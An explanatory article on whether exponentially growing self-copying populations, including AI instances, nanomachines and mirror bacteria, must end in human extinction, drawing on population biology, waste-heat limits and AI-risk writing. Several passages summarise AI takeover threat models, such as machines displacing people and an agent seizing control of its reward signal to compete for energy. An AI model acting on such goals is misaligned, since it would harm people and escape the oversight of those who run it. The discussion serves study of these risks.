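# Does exponential population growth make a conflict that wipes out humanity inevitable?

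## What does the claim say, and what would have to be true?

A population that doubles at regular intervals will outgrow any finite space if nothing stops it. Some writers argue further that such a population must run out of room, come into conflict with its neighbours, and eventually destroy humanity. The population might consist of organisms, self-copying machines, AI systems or another civilization. Anything that copies itself, with or without a mind, is called a replicator. Other writers answer that growth has its own limits, and that populations which tolerate each other can share a finite space. The dispute draws on population biology, economics, the theory of war and, more recently, AI research.

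### Growth, limits and Malthus

A population grows exponentially when it increases by a constant percentage per unit of time, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. Suppose one copy of a program becomes two after a day, four after two days, and so on, so that there are 2^*t* copies after *t* days. There are 1,024 copies after ten days, about a million after twenty, and about a billion after thirty, half of which appear on the final day.

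Even a modest growth rate compounds quickly. At a growth rate of *r* per year, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + *r*), or about 23 years at 3% and five years at 15%. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) think AI could push the growth of electricity demand from 3% to 15% a year. They calculate that any sustained positive growth rate would use up all the energy on Earth, including fusion fuel and sunlight, far sooner than the size of those stocks suggests, and within decades at 15%.

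The carrying capacity of an environment is the largest population that it can sustain, given its resources and how the population uses them. The last part of the definition matters, because a field feeds more people once farmers irrigate it. Nekola, Allen and colleagues (2013), in *The Malthusian-Darwinian dynamic and the trajectory of civilization*, describe two forces at work in every population: exponential growth until resources run short, and biological or cultural adaptation that gets round the shortage. (Logistic growth, the textbook model of a population that slows as it fills its environment, treats the carrying capacity as fixed.)

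People usually trace the argument that population growth leads to trouble to the English clergyman Thomas Malthus and his *Essay on Population* (1798). He was writing against William Godwin, who hoped that a more equal society could end poverty. Malthus assumed that people need food and that "the passion between the sexes" will stay roughly as it is. He argued that unchecked population grows in a geometrical ratio, now called exponential growth, while subsistence grows only in an arithmetical ratio, by the same amount each period. If both start at 1, with population doubling and subsistence rising by 1 each period, then after eight periods population is 256 and subsistence is 9. Since nobody can live without food, some check must hold the number of people down to what the land can feed.

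Malthus also described how the check works. Food that supported seven million people now has to feed seven and a half or eight million. Wages fall, food prices rise, and people put off marrying until the population stops growing. Meanwhile, cheap labour encourages farmers to cultivate more land, the food supply catches up, and the cycle starts again. A population in this cycle stays near the limit of its food supply, often in misery, but it does not die out.

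Malthus called misery "an absolutely necessary consequence" of population's pressure on food, but he called vice only "highly probable", because people can resist temptation. The claim that crowding must end in slaughter therefore goes further than his argument did.

### The modern claim in five steps

A well-known version of the argument, by the computer scientist Bill Joy, is about machines. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) pointed out that a bomb goes off once, whereas one self-replicating robot can become many. He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robotic industries to compete with one another for matter, energy and space, driving up the prices of all three until people could no longer afford the necessities of life and disappeared.

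In *The Limits to AIs*, an essay written with the AI model Claude, Ugo Bardi starts from a 1934 experiment by the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause. Gause put two species of the single-celled *Paramecium* into one flask with one food supply, and one species died out. Bardi sees a parallel in competition for land, which AI systems would need for solar panels and people need for crops. The novelist Liu Cixin makes a similar argument about cosmic civilizations, based on the axioms that they put survival first and keep expanding while the matter in the universe stays constant.

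These versions differ in setting, but all rely on some form of the following chain of reasoning. Each step includes questions for testing it.

1. A population keeps growing exponentially. How long can anything do that, and which self-copying populations could grow fast enough to matter?
2. The population meets a limit that it shares with humans. Which resources would both depend on, and does room in space remove the limit or only postpone the meeting?
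3. The shared limit creates a conflict of interest. When two populations share a limit, must one disappear, or can they leave each other enough, and can such tolerance last if selection favours growth?
4. The conflict of interest becomes war or displacement. Do crowding and scarcity lead to fighting, and would it be rational to fight a rival that grows faster?
5. Humans lose completely. Could that happen even without a war?

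Evidence for one step in an argument is not evidence for the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies this rule to all arguments about AI and extinction, requiring each step to have its own empirical or theoretical support. A sceptical essay in Noema describes the same structure as somewhat reassuring, because a rogue AI would have to get through several stages before causing extinction, and people might notice the danger at each one.

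A conflict of interest need not lead to war, though it is easy to assume without noticing that it will. Two parties have a conflict of interest when one can gain only what the other loses, as when two firms bid for the same site, whether or not they fight. War is organized violence between parties. Simon Goldstein, who uses a similar definition in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) (large-scale, violent and sustained conflict in pursuit of some goal), warns that "most conflicts do not end in war", because war destroys part of what the parties are fighting over. He argues separately that several ordinary causes of war would be unusually strong between humans and AI systems. Parties can also settle disputes over resources peacefully in many ways, and DiGiovanni lists algorithmic trading, litigation and diplomacy among them in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*.

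Displacement occurs when a population declines because others take what it needs, without war. In Moravec's scenario, robots displace people by outbidding them. This requires no attack, so a proof that war is avoidable would not rule it out. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares likewise expect a superhuman AI to kill people largely because it has other uses for what keeps them alive.

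### What counts as losing completely

Extinction means that no humans remain alive. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish it from two outcomes that people often group with it. One is the irreversible collapse of civilization, which may leave many people alive. The other is permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the future but might stay prosperous.

For the claim to be true, a conflict would have to kill everyone, including the last few million survivors. If 99% of eight billion people died, eighty million would remain. According to an analysis in Scientific American, even a nuclear war started by an AI would probably leave survivors who could rebuild the species, because people are too numerous and widely spread for the war to kill everyone. Pandemics are a plausible extinction threat according to the same analysis, so being widely spread does not protect people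 against everything.

Loss of control is even further from extinction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds that researchers use the phrase in different ways. In one account, people gradually lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes as AI takes over more of the economy. Another distinguishes AI systems that exercise power over humans from systems that merely come to decide humanity's future in its place. People are still alive in all of these cases. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that loss of control "would not necessarily be catastrophic". Its comparison with computer viruses is directly relevant to replicators, because viruses have long spread in huge numbers, almost irreversibly, without bringing down the internet. This is reassuring about copying itself, but less so about copies far more capable than a virus.

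### The opposing view

The first argument against the claim is that a population can stop growing before it reaches its limit. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, point out that most scenarios of runaway machines assume the replicators are immortal. Real ones would probably wear out or suffer damage after making some number of copies, and healthy ones might switch to other work once there were enough of them. Malthus noticed that people also limit their numbers, because they consider whether they can feed a child before having one. He thought this restraint kept births down, although he doubted it could do much good because he believed it nearly always led to vice.

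A population may grow to a limit without reaching the one that humans live under. Bardi asks whether AI systems could cover the Earth in panels and answers "Yes, but not necessarily". He compares the situation to a treeline. Trees shade out grass in most places, but they cannot grow above a certain altitude, where grass still can. Solar panels do best in deserts, where few people live, and he estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the ice-free land is poor for panels and decent for people. A panel in orbit receives an uninterrupted 1,360 watts per square metre, against an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground, so a population that runs on electricity has good reason to leave. This is speculation. In Bardi's scenario humans survive, but there are fewer of them and they are short of minerals that the machines have mined.

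A population can also tolerate others, meaning that it leaves them their share although it could take it. Moravec himself thought that governments might use taxes to support people in comfort on what robots produce, "perhaps for a long while". Tolerance may also require little sacrifice. A commenter in the forum discussion *But why would the AI kill us?* guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay an expanding AI by closer to a month than a year and take a minuscule amount of resources. The same commenter thought that people might die anyway, from the pollution of a rapid industrial expansion or because killing them was the easiest way to win a conflict.

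Each of these replies rejects a different step in the argument, and any one of them would be enough to refute it if it held permanently. A defender of the claim will question whether any would, because growth that stops can start again, a population with different needs can develop new ones, and a tolerant population may lose ground to a greedier one.

### What "necessarily" demands

The claim that exponential growth necessarily ends in human extinction means that every exponentially growing population leads to human extinction, under any conditions consistent with such growth. One sound counterexample is enough to disprove the claim, namely a population that grows exponentially and reaches a limit that people share, but leaves them alive.

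Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model a population of AI instances (running copies of AI models) that reproduce and compete. Instances of one lineage sometimes fail together because they share the same weights and infrastructure, and humans restore some of those that fail. An "aligned" instance spends part of its resources on a service to humans, while a "self-directed" instance spends everything on copying itself. If AI lineages cannot restore themselves, a decline in the human population also reduces the AI population and the harm it does, and under the model's assumptions human numbers never reach zero. If the lineages can recover and grow without human help, humanity can be eliminated. Growth alone therefore does not determine the outcome in this model. The model does not show which conditions will hold in the world.

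Nor does a counterexample say anything about how likely extinction is. One drunk driver who gets home safely refutes the claim that drunk driving always kills, and nobody should take comfort from it. Probabilities need a different kind of argument. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, tried one on a neighbouring question in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021): he put a rough probability on each premise and arrived at about 5% for an existential catastrophe by 2070, which he raised to more than 10% a year later. The same treatment of the five steps shows how much depends on the links. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole chain has a chance of about 33%. At 95% each, it is 77%. (These figures are illustrations, and they leave out every other route to extinction.)

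Prominent statements of the competition argument are about how likely catastrophe is. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, describe an AI agent trained by rewards that gains control of its own reward signal. More energy always makes that signal a little safer, so the agent would compete with people "for every joule of usable energy on Earth". A single agent that can always use more energy is enough to create this conflict, even if it never copies itself. In an interview that Slashdot quoted under the title *Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity*, Cohen called competition "unavoidable" in a world of finite resources, but he called catastrophe "likely", and only under the conditions that the research had identified. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could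 present a serious danger to humans* lists two assumptions behind the conclusion.

In a weaker sense, "inevitable" can mean nearly certain over a long enough time. Even a risk that is small in any one century can become a near certainty over many. With a constant 10% chance of extinction per century, humanity has a 35% chance of lasting a thousand years and about a 0.5% chance of lasting five thousand. But this requires the risk to persist. If it starts at 10% and halves every century, the chance of surviving forever is about 81%. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is therefore about whether the danger from a growing population fades as the parties settle down or returns with each new round of growth.

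The word "keeps" in the first step is also ambiguous. If it means that the population grows exponentially forever, the claim can't be refuted, but only because nothing in a finite space grows that way. If it means exponential growth for a time, whatever happens afterward, the claim covers real bacteria, people and AI instances, and a population that levels off alongside its neighbours counts against it.

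## How long can anything grow exponentially?

The standard model of a population that grows into a limit is the logistic equation:

*dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)*

Here *N* is the size of the population and *t* is time, so *dN/dt* is how fast the population is growing at a given moment, for example in individuals per year. *K* is the carrying capacity. The rate *r* is the growth that each member would contribute if nothing were in short supply. (For small percentages, *r* is almost the same as the yearly growth rate used so far.)

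The bracket reduces each member's contribution to growth as *N* rises. While *N* is tiny compared with *K*, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential (*dN/dt ≈ rN*). At half the carrying capacity, each member contributes half as much growth as at the start, and at 90% it contributes a tenth as much. Growth stops when *N* equals *K*. Above *K*, the bracket is negative and the population shrinks.

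Suppose a population starts at 1% of its carrying capacity, *K*, and its growth rate, *r*, is 5% a year. Exponential growth would take it to *K* in about 92 years. Logistic growth would take it only halfway to *K* in that time, and it would need about as long again to reach 99%. But the two curves are hard to tell apart early on. At a tenth of the carrying capacity, logistic growth per member has slowed by only a tenth, which errors in counting could easily hide. A long record of exponential growth is therefore weak evidence that it will continue.

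In the equation, the population also responds to crowding immediately. Real populations respond late, because animals born in a good year still have to eat in a bad one. If growth slows according to how large the population was some time ago, the population can overshoot *K*. In the usual version of the equation with a delay, this happens once *r* multiplied by the delay exceeds about 0.37. At 5% growth a year, the delay has to be longer than seven years, while a population that doubles every day overshoots with a delay of about 13 hours.

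### Overshoot on St Matthew Island

The best-known case of overshoot comes from St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea, where the US Coast Guard released 29 young reindeer in 1944. The island had no wolves and plenty of lichen, the reindeer's main winter food. According to the Alaska Game Commission's *Caribou Management Studies* (1958), the herd had grown by an average of 34% a year, to about 1,350 by 1957, and the animals were in excellent condition. There were 6,000 in the summer of 1963. When the biologist David Klein returned in 1966, he found 42.

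Klein explained the crash in a 1968 paper, reprinted by Lee (2023) in *Note to File*. Between 1957 and 1963, the average weight of adult females had fallen by 38% and of adult males by 43%, and lichen had almost disappeared from the winter diet. The skeletons had no fat left in the marrow, so the animals had starved, probably in February and March 1964, during one of the snowiest winters on record in the region. Klein concluded that food supply, interacting with the climate, had controlled the size of the herd.

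In *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited*, Miller, Barry and Calvert think that the weather alone would have been enough to cause the crash. They found about 60 fawns per 100 adult females in both 1957 and 1963, and traced Klein's higher figure of 75 for 1957 to an unrepresentative sample. The herd was still growing by 28% a year, close to the fastest rate known for North American caribou. They argue that hunger from overgrazing would have thinned the herd over several years instead of killing 99% of it in one winter. They also point to wild caribou on the Bathurst Island complex in the Canadian Arctic, which declined by 83% in one year at a density of 0.03 animals per square kilometre, compared with about 18 on St Matthew.

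Klein later went back to the weather records with two climatologists. The Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer* describes what they found: 140 inches of snow at the nearest weather station, weeks of storms, and hard crusts on the snow that kept the reindeer from their already depleted food. Nobody was on the island that winter, so we may never know how many reindeer would have survived on fresh pasture. Miller and colleagues accept that the loss of lichen would have checked the herd eventually. But the textbook account, in which a population crashes as a direct result of eating its food supply, is less certain than its fame suggests.

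The influence of weather is clearer on other islands, where the outcome is also harder to predict. *The Role of Lichens, Reindeer, and Climate in Ecosystem Change* (Klein and Shulski, 2011) describes two reindeer herds introduced to the Pribilof Islands in 1911. On St Paul, the herd grew from 25 to more than 2,000 by 1938, but only two animals were left in 1951. On St George, the herd grew from 15 to 222 within 11 years, declined, and then stayed at about 40 to 60 for some 15 years. Hunting probably explains part of the difference, since the St George animals lived closer to the village.

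Overshoot can also lower the carrying capacity, which the logistic equation treats as a constant, *K*. In *Lichen Recovery Following Heavy Grazing by Reindeer Delayed by Climate Warming*, Klein and Shulski (2009) compared St Matthew with neighbouring Hall Island, which the reindeer never reached. Forty-one years after the crash, St Matthew had only 12% as much lichen as similar ground on Hall Island, although a warmer and drier climate had slowed the recovery.

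### Energy and waste heat

Some limits depend much less on local conditions. In *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, the astronomer von Hoerner (1975) imagined all the land on Earth irrigated and planted with wheat or an equally nutritious crop. At 2,500 calories per person per day, this would feed about 180 billion people, 48 times the population of 1972. At 3% growth a year, the population would reach that limit in 129 years.

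Heat would also limit growth, even if fuel were unlimited. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it comes from coal, uranium or fusion, and the Earth can lose more heat only by getting warmer. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculated how long a planet could stay habitable while its inhabitants' energy use grew exponentially.

Their present-day figures imply that humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, or 6,000 times as much. The number of years until human energy use matches this is ln 6,000 divided by ln(1 + *g*), where *g* is the yearly growth rate. At 2.3% growth, that is about 380 years. Tom Murphy, a physicist who made a similar argument in 2022, uses 2.3% because it multiplies energy use by about ten every century. If energy use doubled every year, a pace more relevant to machines than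 to people, catching up would take about 12.5 years.

Trouble would begin well before that. In Balbi and Lingam's model, the surface temperature, measured from absolute zero, rises with the fourth root of the total heat the planet has to shed. The table applies their formula to today's energy use, starting from an average surface temperature of 15°C.

| Warming from waste heat alone | Possible effect | Years at 1% growth | Years at 2.3% growth | Years with yearly doubling |
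|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | Collapse of biodiversity | 630 | 270 | 9 |
| 12°C | Large areas too hot for humans and related mammals | 700 | 310 | 10 |
| 42°C | The planet starts to lose its water | 840 | 370 | 12 |
| 54°C | Human energy use equals absorbed sunlight | 870 | 380 | 12.5 |

The model is deliberately simple. It treats the Earth as a single point with one temperature, keeps its reflectivity fixed at 30%, and ignores other climate changes, such as those from carbon dioxide. It also counts all the energy people use as extra heat. Waste heat is currently about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse effect of human emissions. But the results do not depend much on the details, because exponential growth soon offsets even large reductions in waste heat. Cutting waste heat to a tenth would delay the same warming by about a century at 2.3% annual growth, and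 by a little over three years with yearly doubling.

Solar power changes the calculation more, because the sunlight would have arrived anyway and panels add heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. In Balbi and Lingam's idealized case, where panels reflect nothing and turn all the light they absorb into useful energy, the extra heat is about 30% of that from the same amount of nuclear or fossil power. Real panels waste much of the light they absorb, so they would add more heat per unit of useful energy. However, the supply of sunlight is limited. Perfect panels covering the whole planet would collect about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, and energy use growing at 2.3% a year would reach that in about 400 years.

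These calculations assume steady growth, which is a poor forecast. Von Hoerner made a similar calculation in 1972, assuming that the Earth could tolerate only 1°C of warming from waste heat. He used a growth rate of 7% a year, the rate for Western energy consumption, and calculated that the world would reach that limit in 82 years. Based on his figure for 1972 and Balbi and Lingam's for 2022, world energy use roughly tripled in 50 years, growing about 2.3% a year. At 7%, it would have grown almost thirtyfold.

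If each member of a population learns to live on half as much energy, the population can double without using any more. So a limit on energy limits the population only if each member needs some minimum amount. Any physical replicator does, since building and running it takes energy, but the minimum may be far below what its ancestors used. Efficiency can therefore allow many doublings, but not an unlimited number.

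Balbi and Lingam describe three possible outcomes of this growth. A technological species could keep growing until it made its planet uninhabitable and died out. It could slow or stop its growth, perhaps after a collapse that left survivors. Or it could move its energy use into space, where it could radiate heat from a much larger area.

### The limit in space

The Sun puts out about 4 × 10^26 watts, about 20 trillion times what humanity uses now. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilization might take apart a large planet to build a shell around its star and catch all of the star's energy. Energy use growing at 2.3% a year would still reach the Sun's full output in about 1,350 years, or in 44 years if it doubled every year. Living space would also run out. Von Hoerner calculated that a shell somewhat larger than Earth's orbit would have about 560 million times Earth's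 surface area, and that a population growing at 2% a year would fill it in about 1,000 years.

Other stars offer much more, but nothing can reach them faster than light. If a civilization spreads in every direction at the speed of light, after *t* years it occupies a sphere with a radius of *t* light years. The sphere's volume is proportional to *t*³, so it grows at a proportional rate of 3/*t* a year, which is 3% after 100 years, 1% after 300 and 0.1% after 3,000. After 300 years, a population that keeps growing by 1% a year grows faster than its territory and gets more crowded every year.

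If a population keeps its density constant while it grows at a rate *r*, the volume of its territory must also grow at *r*, and the edge has to move faster the further out it is. The edge reaches the speed of light, *c*, at a radius of 3*c*/*r*, where *c* is one light year per year. At von Hoerner's 2%, the radius is 150 light years. In 2002 the engineer Colin McInnes called this boundary the "light cage", and at 1% it lies 300 light years out. For comparison, the Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across.

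Von Hoerner estimated that there are 30,000 habitable planets within 150 light years, and that a population growing at 2% a year would fill them all in 500 years. He seems to have made a mistake, because his own figure for the density of stars gives about 31,000 stars in that sphere, not 500,000, and so only about 1,900 habitable planets. But correcting this sixteenfold error only shortens the time from 500 years to about 380.

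This calculation assumes that ships travel at nearly the speed of light from the first day and that settlers fill each planet without delay. Real expansion would be slower, so exponential growth would end sooner. The civilization could still keep expanding, with its population growing in proportion to *t*³ for a very long time. That growth is not exponential, but it may be more than enough to affect anyone in the way.

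### Growth that stops early

Growth can stop because something runs out, but human populations have often stopped growing while they still had plenty of food, through what demographers call the demographic transition. Before it, birth and death rates are both high and the population grows slowly. Then better food, sanitation and medicine bring the death rate down. Births stay high for a while, so the population grows fast. Finally, people have fewer children as more children survive, women get more education, contraception spreads and raising a child becomes more expensive. Growth then slows or reverses.

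In the logistic equation, as in Malthus's theory, a population grows while resources are plentiful and stops growing when they become scarce. But in the demographic transition, births have fallen furthest in countries with more food than people have ever had before. Something other than carrying capacity must have caused this, and models of animals running out of pasture leave it out.

Von Hoerner's forecast shows how misleading this can be. When he wrote, the world's population was growing by 2% a year, and the growth rate had been rising along with the population for centuries. Continuing the curve gave an infinite population in 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot had earlier calculated the date as Friday 13 November 2026. Von Hoerner expected a drastic change within a few decades, not an infinite number of people, and he saw no sign in the data that growth was slowing. But the growth rate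 had peaked in the 1960s. It is now below 1%, and the world has a little over eight billion people, compared with the 11 billion that steady growth at 2% would have produced.

The United Nations projected in 2024 that the world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly by 2100. The date and height of the peak may well be wrong, because they depend heavily on assumptions about births in countries where fertility is still high. Even so, a peak near 10 billion would be far below von Hoerner's 180 billion.

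Expansion into new territory can stop early too. In *Exponential Expansion*, Finney (1985) studied past migrations for clues about whether humans would fill the galaxy, and found that "No specific migration has ever gone unchecked." Between 1405 and 1435, China sent some of the largest fleets in the world across the Indian Ocean and down the coast of Africa. Then the government abandoned the voyages, let the ships rot, and by 1500 had made it a capital offence to build a seagoing junk with more than two masts. Historians disagree about the reason, but there was still ocean left to explore. Stopping growth can also involve harsh measures. On Tahiti, where about 35,000 people lived in what Finney calls a rough balance with their resources, society restricted the right to have children and may have practised widespread female infanticide.

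Low fertility may not last. Some groups have many more children than others, and if their children do the same, those groups will make up a growing share of the population. Suppose 1% of ten billion people belong to groups that grow by 2% a year, while everyone else declines by 1% a year. After about 154 years, the fast-growing groups will make up half the population. The total will have fallen to about 4.2 billion, but it will already be rising again, and the fast-growing groups will soon make up most of it. Finney describes arguments about space settlement that use the same logic, in which expansion continues as long as one group keeps founding colonies, however many others lose interest.

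This only works if children keep their parents' habits. If couples in a high-fertility group have four children each, but half of those children grow up to have small families like their neighbours', only two are left to replace their parents and the group stops growing. Family sizes have fallen across whole societies within two or three generations, including in many families that had long been large. This suggests that circumstances can overpower inheritance, at least for a time. It is weaker evidence about the next thousand years, because even a small difference in family size can have a large effect through selection if it persists that long. The demographic transition may therefore not end growth permanently, though its reversal isn't certain either.

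If exponential growth resumed, the same limits on heat, sunlight and the speed of light would eventually stop it, but it could end in different ways. Of the reindeer herds introduced to three islands in the same sea, one fell to 42 animals, another fell to two, and the third stayed small and about the same size for years.

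## Which self-copying populations could grow fast enough to matter?

A typical bacterium weighs about 10^-15 kilograms, and the fastest-growing kinds divide every 15 to 20 minutes. If one bacterium and all its descendants divided every 20 minutes, they would outweigh all other life on Earth after 102 doublings, or 34 hours. Bacteria have never done this in their billions of years of existence because they run out of food, viruses and amoebae kill them, and each species can live only on certain substances in certain conditions.

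A short doubling time is therefore weak evidence of danger. The number of doublings a population can complete before something stops it matters more. Arguments about runaway replicators mostly concern three kinds that might escape the usual checks: machines about the size of bacteria, bacteria whose molecules are mirror images of ordinary ones, and AI systems. AI systems have two rows in the table because copying a program is much quicker than building a computer to run it.

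| Replicator | Does it exist? | Possible doubling time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying nanomachines | No, and some researchers doubt that it can | 100 to 1,000 seconds | Waste heat, energy, scarce elements |
| Mirror bacteria | No, and probably not before the mid-2030s | Unknown in the wild; with suitable food, the same as for the matching ordinary strain | Food, and whatever predators and immune defences still work |
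| AI instances on existing computers | Yes | Minutes to copy the files | Chips and electricity |
| Robots and factories that build more of themselves | Not without human workers | About a year at first | Materials, energy, and any part that they cannot make |

### Self-copying nanomachines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined an "assembler", a machine smaller than a cell that builds things by placing atoms and molecules one after another. In his estimate of how fast it could copy itself, which Freitas and Merkle reprint, he assumed that the assembler, its computer and its instructions would contain a billion atoms and that it could place a million atoms a second. A copy would then take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. After ten hours and 36 doublings, one machine would become more than 68 billion, and in less than a day the machines would together weigh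 a ton.

Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the grey goo problem. But his calculation assumes machines floating in a bottle of chemicals, with all the materials and energy they need.

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, worked out what would slow the machines down outside the bottle. ("Ecophagy" means eating the environment.) He started with a single machine of 70 million atoms that copies itself in 100 seconds, ten times faster than Drexler's. All life on Earth weighs about 5 × 10^15 kg, and about 23% of that is carbon, so machines built mostly of carbon could reach a total mass of about 1.2 × 10^15 kg. The number of doublings needed is

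*log₂(1.2 × 10^15 / 1.7 × 10^-18) ≈ 109*

where 1.7 × 10^-18 kg is the mass of the first machine. At 100 seconds each, 109 doublings take about three hours. At Drexler's 1,000 seconds, they take 30.

Several obstacles would slow the machines' growth. Wind would need about a month to carry them around the world from a single place. The designs engineers had sketched by then contained far more sulphur than living things do, and waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower. Rocks hold plenty of some elements but hardly any usable energy, so the machines would have to live on plants and animals. None of these obstacles is firm, because more release sites could get around the first, a different design could get around the second, and plants and animals contain a lot of energy.

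Heat is harder to avoid. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machine would give off about 100 megajoules, roughly as much as burning two kilograms of petrol. The Earth can shed extra heat only by getting warmer. If warming were limited to about 4°C, the last doubling, in which the machines consume the second half of the biosphere, would take about 20 months. If the surface reached the boiling point of water, above which the machines' food would boil, the last doubling would still take about 12 days.

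So a population like this would grow quickly at first and then much more slowly. One of Freitas's examples caps the Earth's average surface temperature at 27°C. The first 92 or so doublings take less than three hours and produce 50 million tonnes of machines, about 0.001% of the mass of all life. Heat then limits growth, and the last 17 doublings take about seven months. Freitas concluded that people watching for the heat could detect the machines early enough to respond.

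His figure of 20 months is rough and seems to err in both directions. It covers only the last doubling, and he estimates that the whole heat-limited phase lasts about twice as long. But he also counts 100 megajoules for every kilogram of the biosphere, when at most 23% of that mass could become machines and only half of those would be built in the last doubling. Counting only the machines built then would cut the time by a factor of almost nine. With both corrections, the heat-limited phase lasts four or five months at 4°C of warming, which leaves less time to respond but is still far longer than three hours.

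Much more efficient machines would be a bigger problem for the argument. Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory, which would shorten the last doubling from 20 months to about 14 hours. Freitas knew of no design that could do this. He also doubted that early machines would be much more efficient than living cells, which still use about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon despite evolving for a very long time.

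Slow replicators might never destroy the biosphere, because plants grow back. Freitas estimated that the biosphere could replace between 0.4% and 10% of its mass each year. Machines that consumed less than this could live off it indefinitely, as grazing animals do.

People who detected the machines might also not be able to stop them. Freitas thought adequate defences were easy to conceive, but the ones he had in mind relied on nanotechnology as advanced as the replicators. If one group built replicators before anyone built those defences, months of warning might not help much.

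Drexler later argued that people had paid too much attention to runaway replicators. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix pointed out that manufacturing with molecular precision doesn't require machines that live and reproduce on their own. A fixed factory could do the same work with materials and power that people supply, so it wouldn't need to consume forests for raw material. They thought runaway replicators could only result from deliberate and difficult engineering, and they worried more about deliberate misuse of the technology.

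This makes a laboratory accident much less plausible, but it doesn't rule out a malicious builder or exponential growth. If a factory can make another factory, the number of factories can keep doubling for as long as people supply them. Both possibilities are still theoretical, because nobody has built a molecular assembler. Some researchers, including the chemist Richard Smalley, have doubted that anyone can.

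### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. In all known life, the building blocks of DNA and RNA (nucleotides) are right-handed, while those of proteins (amino acids) are left-handed. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. People would have to make it, because ordinary bacteria could not evolve into one. Evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse all of a cell's large molecules at once.

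Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, that nobody should create mirror bacteria. The 38 authors included two Nobel laureates and several researchers who had hoped to create such bacteria themselves. Most of the group had at first been sceptical that mirror bacteria could pose major risks.

Viruses, antibodies and digestive enzymes work by fitting the shapes of other molecules. Mirror bacteria would be dangerous because their molecules are mirror images of the usual ones, and a left hand does not fit into a right-handed glove. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria. Many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to consume them, and most antibiotics that competing microbes produce might not affect them.

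Immune systems also depend on shape. To start an immune response, immune cells cut foreign proteins into pieces and display them to other cells. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably lead to antibodies. Ordinary bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system usually clears them. Adamala and colleagues worry that mirror bacteria entering the same way would multiply and could kill the host. They expect similar weaknesses in plants and in animals without backbones, although researchers know less about those immune systems.

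A mirror bacterium would also have a disadvantage, because much of the food around it would have the wrong handedness. Similarly, people can taste left-handed glucose but get no energy from it. However, some nutrients have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues think many natural environments contain enough of them for common bacteria to grow.

Whether a population grows depends on the balance between reproduction and death. Suppose a population of ordinary bacteria in soil doubles every day, but predators and viruses kill half of it, so its size stays the same. Suppose also that mirror bacteria are worse at finding food and reproduction increases their numbers by only 40% a day, but just 10% of them die. Their population then grows by 26% a day, doubling every three days and increasing a thousandfold in a month. The mirror bacteria take over despite reproducing more slowly than the ordinary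 bacteria, at least until food runs short.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Adamala and colleagues say that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, but they don't predict them. In The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* (2026), researchers at the National University of Singapore accept that many of the risks are extrapolations, and that some important questions, such as whether mirror bacteria would outcompete ordinary ones, cannot be settled without creating mirror bacteria. The best evidence comes from experiments with single molecules and from knowledge of immune deficiencies and invasive species. It makes the danger plausible but doesn't give the growth rate.

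If the fears are right, mirror bacteria would be harder to stop than grey goo. They would presumably give off about as much heat as ordinary bacteria, so unusual warming would not reveal them. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could use them throughout the world's soils and oceans, where the bacteria would keep evolving. The first strain could be made dependent on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but bacteria can evolve to escape such a safeguard, and people can remove it.

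Unlike other invasive species, mirror bacteria do not exist yet. Adamala and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the ability to make them was at least ten years away and would require large investments. Two of them gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health in 2025. In 2026, scientists at the University of Minnesota reported that they had assembled a synthetic cell, nicknamed SpudCell, from non-living components, and that it could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It is not a mirror cell, and the Singapore researchers do not consider it alive, but they see it as one reason to think that mirror bacteria may be possible sooner than people had believed.

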